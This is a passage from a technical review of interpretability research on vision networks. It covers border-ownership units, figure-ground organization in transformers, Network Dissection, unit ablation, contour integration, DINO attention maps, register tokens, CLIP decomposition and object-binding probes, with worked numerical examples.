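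The L2 norm also does not distinguish excitation from inhibition or account for how often the inputs fire. The name "object boundary detector" is based on the weights, optimized images and example photographs. A direct test would compare the neurons' activity with hand-drawn object outlines to show how often the neurons fire at markings inside an object.

### Which side owns the border

A boundary usually belongs to only one of the two areas it separates. The outline of a cup is the edge of the cup, while the table continues behind it. *Border ownership* is the assignment of an edge to one side. When a viewer switches from seeing a vase to seeing two faces in Edgar Rubin's famous picture, the same lines are assigned to the other side.

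Some neurons in the visual cortex signal which side of an edge belongs to the object. *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex* describes them as most prominent in areas V2 and V4. Such a neuron might fire more when an edge is the right side of a square than when an identical edge is the left side of another square. The two images are identical within the neuron's classical receptive field, the area where a stimulus can make it fire by itself, so the difference in firing must come from what lies outside that area. *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes* found that a subset of V2 cells in monkeys signalled border ownership consistently in photographs, and in agreement with their responses to simple squares.

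A high-low frequency detector gives weak evidence about which side of a border belongs to the object, because photographers usually focus on the object in front. But the blurred side is sometimes nearer, as when someone takes a picture through a fence. Neurons such as 3b:345 can help locate a border, but they don't give even this evidence, since they respond the same way whichever side has finer detail.

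*Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* (Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur, 2019) presents a hand-designed model of border ownership. Edge cells feed grouping cells, which combine local evidence over a larger area into a rough outline of an object and send signals back to the edge cells. Such a model shows how neurons could compute border ownership, but not whether a network would learn to do it.

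*Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* (Ye, Wessel and Franken, 2025) reviews earlier networks that developed border ownership units through training. One learned to separate handwritten digits from their background. Another learned to segment scenes, but its units depended on differences inside the classical receptive field and did not tolerate changes in size. A third, trained on single objects without labels, failed when a scene contained more than one object.

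Ye and colleagues examined PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. It had trained on recordings from cars in Germany and had never received outlines or object labels. They showed it squares and selected units whose classical receptive field contained the middle of one side of the square but none of the other sides. For each unit, they compared its responses when the square lay to the left or right of that border, with both possible arrangements of light and dark:

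$$\mathrm{BOI}=\frac{(L_1+L_2)-(R_1+R_2)}{L_1+L_2+R_1+R_2}$$

Here *L* and *R* are the responses to a square on the left and on the right, and the numbers stand for the two contrasts across the border. A unit that responds with 8 and 6 when the square is on the left and with 4 and 2 when it is on the right has an index of 8/20 = 0.4. A unit that responds with 8 to one contrast and 2 to the other, whichever side the square is on, has an index of 0.

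After averaging over orientations, 20% to 40% of the selected units in three of PredNet's higher modules showed significant ownership signals, compared with 5% expected by chance. The share was 8.7% in the corresponding module closest to the image. The preference remained when the square's size and position changed. It also persisted for several frames after the rest of the square disappeared, leaving an ambiguous border, as it does in monkeys.

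A second copy of PredNet was trained on sequences of identical frames, so it only had to reproduce still images. It did not develop a significant share of such units. This suggests that the need to predict motion produced them, perhaps because the parts of an object move together, so knowing which pixels belong to the object helps with prediction.

Ye and colleagues also found that, in most modules, silencing ownership units increased the prediction error on videos of moving squares more than silencing other units did, even when both groups had responded equally strongly to the videos. In real driving videos, the difference was clear in only one module, and the sample was too small to rule out greater activity in the ownership units as the cause. They do not explain how the units compute ownership or how the network uses it.

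The paper argues that feedforward networks, which send signals only from earlier to later layers, seem unable to bring in the necessary context. Evidence from one such network is not enough to support a claim about feedforward networks in general. Vision transformers are also feedforward, but every patch can receive information from the whole image in the first block.

### Convex shapes in BEiT

Work on vision transformers has examined a related problem, figure-ground organization, which is the separation of an object (the figure) from its surroundings (the ground). People tend to see convex areas, which bulge outwards, as the figure. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) looked for the source of the same preference in BEiT. This transformer learned to fill in missing patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes, each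 representing a small piece of image.

Researchers generated 10,000 black-and-white images of darts, four-sided shapes with a notch on one side, and hid the patches around the notch for BEiT to fill in. Filling the gap with black turns the dart into a solid triangle and assigns the area to the figure, while filling it with white keeps the notch and assigns the area to the ground. BEiT reliably completed the triangle.

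Arnold and Gröbner then measured how much each attention head raised the score of the black codes over that of the white ones. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so each head's direct contribution can be calculated separately. The running total stayed close to zero until the last layer and then shifted towards the triangle, with large differences between images. One head in the first block pushed slightly but consistently towards the triangle, and one in the tenth block pushed towards the notch.

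Multiplying the output of the first of these heads by 0.3 moved BEiT's predictions from the triangle towards the notch. This shows that the preference for convex shapes depends on the head. Arnold and Gröbner also take it as proof that the head introduces the preference, but the head may have a more general function that filling in the triangle requires. It is in the first block, which every later block builds on, so weakening it can change many things at once.

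*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared 25 vision transformers using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. The probes learned from photographs to classify patches as figure or ground. The best reached 98.2% accuracy on new photographs. Probes on untrained networks did much worse, so the information comes from training the networks.

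The study then applied the same probes to artificial images without further training. In all 25 models, they identified areas surrounded by background better than simple rules based on size or position, often almost perfectly. Most also favoured convex areas, though less strongly. There was no clear preference for symmetrical ones. The probes show what information the activations contain, but *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* draws no conclusion about whether the networks use it. The study also left out patches that straddle a border, so it tested whether the activations indicate which area is the object, not how a model finds the object's edge.

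### Frequency cues in newer models

Evidence on whether newer models still use frequency is mostly indirect. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification*, trained classifiers on artificial data in which different frequency bands distinguished the classes. The networks first learned whichever frequencies were most distinctive, high or low. This suggests that a network's use of frequency depends heavily on its training data, and that networks trained on photographs with blurred backgrounds would still benefit from using frequency.

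Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, compared more than 150 models. They calculated the energy *E*(ω) of each model's heat maps at each frequency ω, then averaged the frequencies, weighted by energy. More accurate models had lower averages, and transformers had slightly lower averages than convolutional networks of the same accuracy. They conclude that better models rely more on low-frequency features.

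However, the measure describes frequencies in the heat map, not in the photograph. If a model recognises a dog by its fine fur, the map may show one large smooth patch over the dog, which counts as low frequency. A model can also rely on low frequencies overall and still use a change in frequency to locate an outline.

The comparison of 25 transformers provides more direct evidence on this. It included images in which random textures or plain colours replaced the contents of the figure and the ground. Probes for several models were just as accurate on these images as on the original photographs, so those probes cannot depend on the object having the finer texture.

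Random textures still leave a frequency change at most outlines, and a detector that ignores polarity, like 3b:345, could find it. Plain colours remove that change because both sides are smooth. Most models trained to recognise objects, like InceptionV1, performed poorly on the plain colours and better on the random textures. This is consistent with the models still needing some texture to separate an object from its background, although plain-colour images also differ from their training photographs in other ways.

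Probes on the early layers provide similar evidence. They could partly separate figure from ground in photographs, but fell to about chance on the artificial images. Their success on photographs must therefore come from something that often accompanies a foreground object without defining it. Sharp focus is one candidate, but the study did not test focus separately from colour and other differences in texture.

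## Convolutional units that mark out objects

Some units, mostly in later layers, respond across an object, whereas object boundary detectors respond along its edge. When researchers enlarge such a unit's activation map to the size of the photograph, the active area roughly covers a bed, a lamp or an aeroplane. These units develop even in networks whose training labels name no objects.

### Object detectors in scene classifiers

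*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla et al., 2014) compared two copies of AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers. One was trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs labeled with 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery".

Researchers tested which objects the scene network relied on, using photographs in which people had outlined every object. They removed one object at a time, always the one that mattered least to the score for the correct scene, until the network changed its answer. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms and the wall in 28%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstores.

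Crowd workers then labelled individual units. They looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most, with the active area marked, wrote down what the images had in common and picked out the exceptions. Of the 256 units after the last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels.

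A bed is strong evidence for a bedroom, so a unit that responds to beds helps the network classify the scene correctly. Because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, the unit responds wherever the bed appears in the image. Its activations therefore show the bed's location, although training never required the network to locate objects.

Two correlations fit this explanation. Across object classes, the number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scene photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative clue. An object's usefulness for recognizing scenes therefore predicts its number of units better than its frequency does. However, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the network may also use textures or parts.

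### Network Dissection as an algorithm

Labelling units by hand is slow, and different people use different words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the task by treating every unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing. They combined several datasets into one called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, while those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. The method has four steps:

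1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in values smoothly between neighbouring positions, and keep the pixels that reach the threshold.
3. Compare these pixels with the labelled mask of every concept.
4. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided the match is above 0.04.

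The measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU). If $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels where unit *k* is active in image *x*, and $L_c(x)$ is the set that belongs to concept *c*, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The top counts the pixels that are in both sets, and the bottom counts those in at least one. A perfect match scores 1.

An invented dataset of 16 images, each 224 by 224 pixels, has 802,816 pixels in all. The threshold leaves the unit active on about 0.5% of them, or about 4,000. Thirteen of the images contain no dogs and no active pixels, so only the other three affect the unit's score for "dog".

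| Image | Active pixels | Dog pixels | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dog | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Shaggy rug | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Short-haired dog | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 13,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |

The IoU is 2,000/15,000 = 0.13, well above the cutoff. If no other concept scores higher, the method labels the unit a dog detector, even though the unit missed one dog entirely and responded to a rug.

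### Matches by layer and architecture

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, break down the interpretable units in AlexNet trained on Places. They counted a unit as interpretable if raters agreed with a description that other people had written for it, not if it passed the IoU cutoff.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
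|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. The 22 object units in conv2 probably each respond to a pattern that often occurs on an object, rather than to the object itself. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues covered small patches of photographs to see which parts affected a unit, and found that units at this depth depended on an area only about 37 pixels wide.

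Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the automatic method to a larger network, VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and was trained on 365 kinds of scene. They raised the active share from 0.5% to 1% and used a segmentation program to produce the masks. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, counting each concept once even if several units matched it. Two layers earlier, the figures were 28, 25, 9 and 8.

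The 2017 comparison of architectures used the last convolutional layer of each network. ResNet had units for the most distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced units for more concepts than training on ImageNet. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, developed many texture units but few object units.

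### Rotating the basis

A layer with 256 units represents each position in an image as 256 numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. Earlier work on adversarial examples had suggested that almost any direction in this space might match some concept as well as the axes do.

Bau and colleagues tested the idea by rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random. To see what a rotation does, suppose a layer has only two units, one for lamps with activation *l* and one for beds with activation *b*. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

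$$r_1=\frac{l+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad r_2=\frac{b-l}{\sqrt2}$$

The first responds to both objects, and the second responds positively to beds and negatively to lamps. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so no information is lost and the network's outputs stay the same.

After a full random rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. So the network's own units align unusually well with things people have names for. But random mixtures of units still matched a fifth as many concepts as the original units did, so some of the original matches may be no more meaningful than the matches to random mixtures.

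The experiment compares units only with random directions. Carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than the units do. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that depends on the input, so its framework for testing labels also covers combinations of neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Removing units from a classifier

A match shows that a unit is active where an object is, but not that the network uses the unit. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues set units of VGG-16 to zero without retraining and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They balanced the test so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

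The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on the "ski resort" class detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 units most important to the class lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

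Results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the changes in accuracy on new ones, so the result does not come from choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

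This shows that each class depends mainly on a few units. It is weaker evidence that those units matter because they detect objects, since the ranking did not use the concept labels. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) gave more direct evidence in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU scores alone, which of 365 scene classes would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. On units from two copies of AlexNet not used in training, it was right 39% of the time, far better than guessing.

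### Adding and removing objects in generated images

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. A researcher can compare the activation maps of the generator's units with the objects that appear in the image. The units cannot be detecting those objects, because they are active before the image exists.

In a generator of kitchen scenes, Bau and colleagues found the most matches in a middle layer, with 19 units for objects and 41 for parts of objects. In a generator of church exteriors, they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

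Forcing 20 door units to a high activation added doors whose size and style suited the building. This worked well on walls, especially where a window already existed, but almost never on trees or in the sky. Later layers must therefore combine the signal from the door units with information about the surroundings.

These experiments are more direct than the ones on classifiers because the change is visible in the image. They show that the units help cause trees and doors to appear. Ablation results from a classifier are needed to tell whether a similar unit there plays a matching role.

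### Selective units and overall accuracy

Other ablation experiments seemed to show that selective units are unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others, then

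$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5, and a unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In convolutional networks for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed none. They warned that studying highly selective units, or optimizing images for single units, may be misleading.

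The 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues explains much of the apparent conflict. In AlexNet trained on scenes, removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Overall accuracy hides such losses because it averages over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

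Across the network, removing a selective unit reduced overall accuracy less than removing a less selective one, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy more on the class it affected most. Accuracy on at least one of the 365 classes will usually drop by chance, which may explain part of this effect. Chance cannot explain all of it, because removing a random direction reduced accuracy on its worst-hit class less than removing a unit did.

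The measurements are therefore compatible. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) again found that interpretable units are not critical to generalization, which is also compatible with their having large effects on single classes. However, the broader suggestion that selective units are a poor guide to how the network works does not hold. Morcos and colleagues had already qualified that suggestion by noting that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. For example, a unit that detects snow can contribute to dozens of scene classes and so have low class selectivity.

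The two groups also found similar effects from batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training. It lowered class selectivity in one group's experiments and the number of concept matches in the other's, but did not reduce accuracy. A network can evidently do the same job with its information spread more widely over its units.

### Objections to the labels

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. A unit whose active area is as large as the object's total area can reach it with fewer than 8% of its active pixels on the object. For an object that covers very little of the dataset, that is still far more overlap than chance would produce, but calling such a unit a "detector" overstates how well it picks out the object.

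For large concepts, the same cutoff is strict. The unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, so its score for a concept that covers 12.5% of pixels cannot exceed 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if every active pixel is in the right place. A useful detector can therefore have a low score. An aeroplane unit in VGG-16 had an IoU of 0.09, but a simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the counts.

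Another problem is that the list of concepts may not include what the unit detects. The invented "dog detector" above responded to a long-haired dog and a shaggy rug but not to a short-haired dog, so it looks much more like a fur detector. If the list has no entry for fur, the method can only leave the unit unlabeled or assign it a concept that often occurs with fur.

The OpenAI team found such errors in mixed3b of InceptionV1. Network Dissection matched 3b:372 best with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point to the left. It also weakly matched units that look like curve, boundary or eye detectors with other things, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise. Broden has no label for a curve at a particular orientation.

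The same pattern appeared in AlexNet, where raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Keeping only the best label also hides any second function a unit has. One GoogLeNet unit responds to both jets and white ellipsoids.

Network Dissection is therefore more useful for surveying a whole layer than for determining what a single unit detects. It also does not explain how a unit works. None of these studies traced an object unit's weights back to edges the way the OpenAI team did for curves.

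### Joining edges into a contour

To recognise an object by its outline, a network must connect pieces of edge that may be far apart. Psychologists call this contour integration. Many vision scientists have assumed that it needs connections between neurons in the same layer, or feedback from later layers. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested whether AlexNet, which has neither, can do it.

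Each test image contained 256 small striped patches on an irregular grid. In half the images, 12 patches lined up along a hidden path, and the rest pointed in random directions. Every such image had a partner with the same patches in the same places, but with those 12 turned at random, so the positions of the patches could not reveal which image had the path. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart.

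With random weights, no layer of AlexNet allowed more than 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the best layer reached 68%. The researchers then continued training the whole network on the contour task, and the best layer reached 94.3%.

The retrained network was sensitive to whether each patch continued the line of the last, and not only to whether neighbouring patches had similar orientations. The researchers tested this by shifting the 12 patches sideways off the path by up to 8 pixels, about half a patch, without turning them. Accuracy fell steadily and came close to chance at the largest shift, although the patches were still close together and similarly oriented.

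Doshi and colleagues also built versions of AlexNet with smaller receptive fields, which they called PinholeNets. Units in their fifth convolutional layer had fields 11 to 33 pixels wide, compared with 195 in AlexNet. Neighbouring patches were about 32 pixels apart, so the smallest fields could hold only one patch. After training on contours, accuracy at this layer rose with field size from 52% to 71%, while the standard AlexNet reached 89%.

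Giving the PinholeNets a later layer that covered the whole image did not close the gap. Gradual growth of receptive fields therefore seems to matter, because it lets each layer join a few nearby pieces of a contour and pass longer pieces to the next. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 builds arcs from lines in much the same way. The PinholeNets still reached 46% to 54% accuracy on ImageNet, not far below AlexNet, so much of that task can be solved from small local patterns. This may explain why ordinary training does so little for contour integration.

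How closely the networks matched people depended on the training images. In an experiment, 78 participants found gentle contours easily and strongly bent ones much less easily. A network trained on a wide range of curvatures did not show this decline, and its responses to individual image pairs had a correlation of only 0.19 with human accuracy. For a network trained only on paths that turned by 20 degrees from one patch to the next, the correlation was 0.77, close to the highest possible given the consistency of the human data.

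The study shows that a feedforward network can integrate contours, but it does not establish that ordinary classifiers do so or that the brain works this way. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, quotes Doshi as saying that the result does not mean recurrence is unimportant. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) emphasizes large-scale training data more than architecture, but the PinholeNets show that the wrong architecture can prevent a network from learning the task.

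Newer networks did no better without extra training. A ResNet-50 reached about 69%, and a vision transformer reached only 58%, even though its attention heads can compare distant patches directly and group the patches of an object in photographs. But the transformer's classifier used only the class token, a single vector that summarises the image, so the vectors for the individual patches could still have contained information about the contour.

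## Attention heads and subspaces that group patches into objects

Researchers have also found object-shaped patterns inside vision transformers trained without object outlines. Such a pattern may support three claims. The weakest is that a researcher can turn some internal map into a mask, a set of pixels that covers the object. A stronger claim is that the model represents which patches belong together, and the strongest is that it uses this information in its computation.

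### How attention can group patches

Each attention head computes three vectors for every patch from its activations $x_i$: a query $q_i=W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i=W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i=W_Vx_i$. The three matrices are learned. The weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j*, and the average that patch *i* receives, are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

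where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights that a patch gives out always add up to 1.

Suppose an invented image has four patches: a dog's head, the dog's back and two patches of grass. *d* is 4, and the query and key are both (2, 0, 0, 0) for the dog patches and (0, 2, 0, 0) for the grass. The dot product of a query and a key is then 4 for two patches of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39 and 1. The dog's head therefore gives each dog patch, including itself, a weight of 7.39/16.78 = 0.44 and each grass patch a weight of 0.06. If the value is 1 for the head, because it has an ear, and 0 for the other patches, each dog patch receives 0.44 and each grass patch 0.06, which spreads information about the ear across the dog.

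The formula does not refer to objects, however. If a brown rug with the same key as the dog replaces one of the grass patches, the dog's head patch gives a weight of 0.32 to each dog patch and to the rug, and 0.04 to the remaining grass. The attention head is then grouping patches by appearance. It can separate the dog from the rug only if earlier layers have added information that differs between them, such as position.

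Patches of one object also don't have to attend to each other. Queries and keys are computed with different matrices, so the dog's queries might match keys elsewhere in the image. Two patches with the same query always have the same attention weights, whichever patches they attend to.

### Foreground maps in DINO

The best-known object maps come from DINO, a self-supervised training method, meaning that it needs no human labels, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). DINO trains one copy of a network, the student, to match the output that another copy, the teacher, gives for a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. A small crop may contain only a dog's ear while the large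 one contains the whole dog, so training probably favours features of the main object, which most crops share.

The output comes from the class token, which summarises the image. Caron and colleagues mapped the class token's attention to each patch in the last block, with one map per head. They made a mask from the strongest patches that together contained 60% of the total weight, then compared it with hand-drawn outlines using intersection over union (IoU), the measure that Network Dissection uses for convolutional units. The best head of a small DINO transformer scored 45.9 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for the same architecture trained on labels and 22.0 for a random baseline. Different heads often highlighted different objects or parts.

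These numbers show that a map can serve as a rough mask, but not that the model groups patches, because the map only records which patches the class token attends to. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) plotted the attention of individual patches instead. DINO's last-layer heads highlighted the foreground object even when the chosen patch was in the background. In the invented image, the grass patches would attend to the dog. Heads like these separate the object from its surroundings, but they do not link each patch to the rest of its own region.

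### Maps from other kinds of training

Caron and colleagues suggested that such masks are common to self-supervised methods and much less clear after training on labels. *Teaching Matters* (2022) tested this layer by layer. Three other self-supervised methods, including the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in the pixels of hidden patches, produced maps about as good as DINO's. Late-layer maps were much worse in networks trained on labels and in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The gap was smaller in the early and middle layers, so comparing only the last layers exaggerates how much worse label-trained networks are.

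Architecture also affects how cleanly attention maps outline objects. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) trained CRATE, a transformer with a different internal design, on ordinary class labels. CRATE's maps were much cleaner than those of a standard transformer also trained on class labels, so clean outlines don't require DINO's training method.

### High-norm patches and register tokens

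DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO, has better features for many tasks, but its attention maps contain bright spots in empty parts of the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to patches whose final vectors have about ten times the usual norm, or length. In the largest DINOv2 model, these patches made up 2.37% of the total. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

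The high-norm patches tend to look like their neighbours, so the model loses little by discarding their local content. To find out what they held instead, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 23% of the time from high-norm patches, compared with 42% from normal ones. But they identified the model of aircraft in the photograph 79% of the time from high-norm patches, compared with 17% from normal ones. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. This would explain why the class token attends to these patches, although they are not part of the object.

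Adding a few extra tokens, called registers, from the start of training eliminated the high-norm patches. Registers start with the same learned values for every image and are discarded after the last layer. One register was enough, though most of the experiments used four.

Registers made some models' features much more useful for finding objects. The LOST algorithm compares patch features to draw a box around an object without labels. On one standard photo collection, registers raised the share of images where LOST succeeded from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labels. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used that model's value vectors, which seem to filter out the high-norm patches anyway. Even with registers, DINOv2 did not reach the 61.9% reported for the original DINO.

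Retraining a large model is expensive, so *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified the neurons that create the high norms and edited their activations in the finished model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examined the problem across architectures, counting the 2% of patches with the highest norms in each model as outliers. That rule makes models with different scales comparable, but it finds outliers even in a model with no unusual patches.

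Besides spots, overlap between heads blurs the attention maps. In a photograph of donuts in front of a box, *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found that every DINOv2 head attended at least partly to the box. After training with additional objectives that encouraged heads to specialise, some heads focused on individual donuts and one on the box.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and patch

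An attention map shows how much the class token reads from each patch, but not what it reads there. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured both together. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two vectors of the same length and compares them. Since heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, the image vector is a sum:

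$$M(I)=\sum_{l,h,i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{\,l-1}+\text{(MLP and starting terms)}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight the class token gives to patch *i* in head *h* of layer *l*, $z_i^{\,l-1}$ holds that patch's activations, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the transformation the head applies to them, and *P* maps the result into the space shared by images and captions. The formula omits a normalization step that the full method accounts for.

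Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms mattered by replacing some with their averages over many images. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Nearly all the rest of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers.

Adding up the terms for one head gives that head's contribution. An algorithm matched each head's output with short text descriptions. For some heads, these descriptions mainly concerned one property, such as colour, shape, number of objects or location. Many other heads had no clear role.

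Gandelsman and colleagues tested these labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that places water birds and land birds on backgrounds of either type. Models often classify the bird by its background. When they replaced the contributions of the location heads with their averages, the large model's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Replacing those of ten random heads instead gave at most 57.7% in five attempts. Part of CLIP's information about the background therefore passes through heads that aren't needed to identify the bird. The gain was much smaller in a still larger model, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

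Adding up the terms for one patch shows how much that patch contributes to the match with a caption such as "an image of a dog". Keeping only the patches that score above a threshold gives a mask. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, the masks had a mean IoU of 54.5, compared with 43.8 for raw attention and 47.5 for the best earlier method in the comparison. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applied a related method to CLIP models built on a convolutional network. There, combining neurons with attention heads gave better masks than using either alone.

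The terms add up to the model's actual output, so these masks are also evidence about what CLIP uses. They show that the patches on the dog contribute most of the score for "dog". But they don't show that CLIP represents which patches belong together. Each patch might look enough like a dog to contribute separately, and two dogs side by side would form a single mask. The method also measures only direct effects, so it doesn't trace the information that earlier layers brought into a patch's vector from elsewhere in the image.

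### Probing for object binding

Psychologists call the joining of separate features into one object *object binding*. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for it directly. They trained probes to predict from the vectors of two patches, *x* and *y*, whether both belonged to the same object. The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset in which people had outlined every object.

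The form of the probe matters. A linear probe gives each patch a score *u* and adds the two scores. If a patch of object A scores $u_A$ and a patch of object B scores $u_B$, then two patches of A score $2u_A$, two patches of B score $2u_B$, and a mixed pair scores exactly the average of these, $u_A+u_B$. A probe that accepts both same-object pairs must therefore accept the mixed pair as well. Li and colleagues got their best results with a quadratic probe, which multiplies the vectors:

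$$p(\text{same object})=\sigma(x^{\top}Wy+b)$$

The function σ turns the score into a probability. If patches of object A have the value +1 along some direction and patches of object B have −1, the product of two patches' values is +1 if they belong to the same object and −1 if they don't. Attention also multiplies one patch's vector by another's, so a head could in principle use the same signal.

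Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The table gives each large model's best layer and that layer's depth as a fraction of the network.

| Model | Training | Accuracy of the probe | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised, matching crops | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| ViT | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

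MAE's attention maps produce masks about as good as DINO's, but a probe can barely identify which of its patches belong to the same object. Producing good masks is therefore weak evidence that a model represents objects as units.

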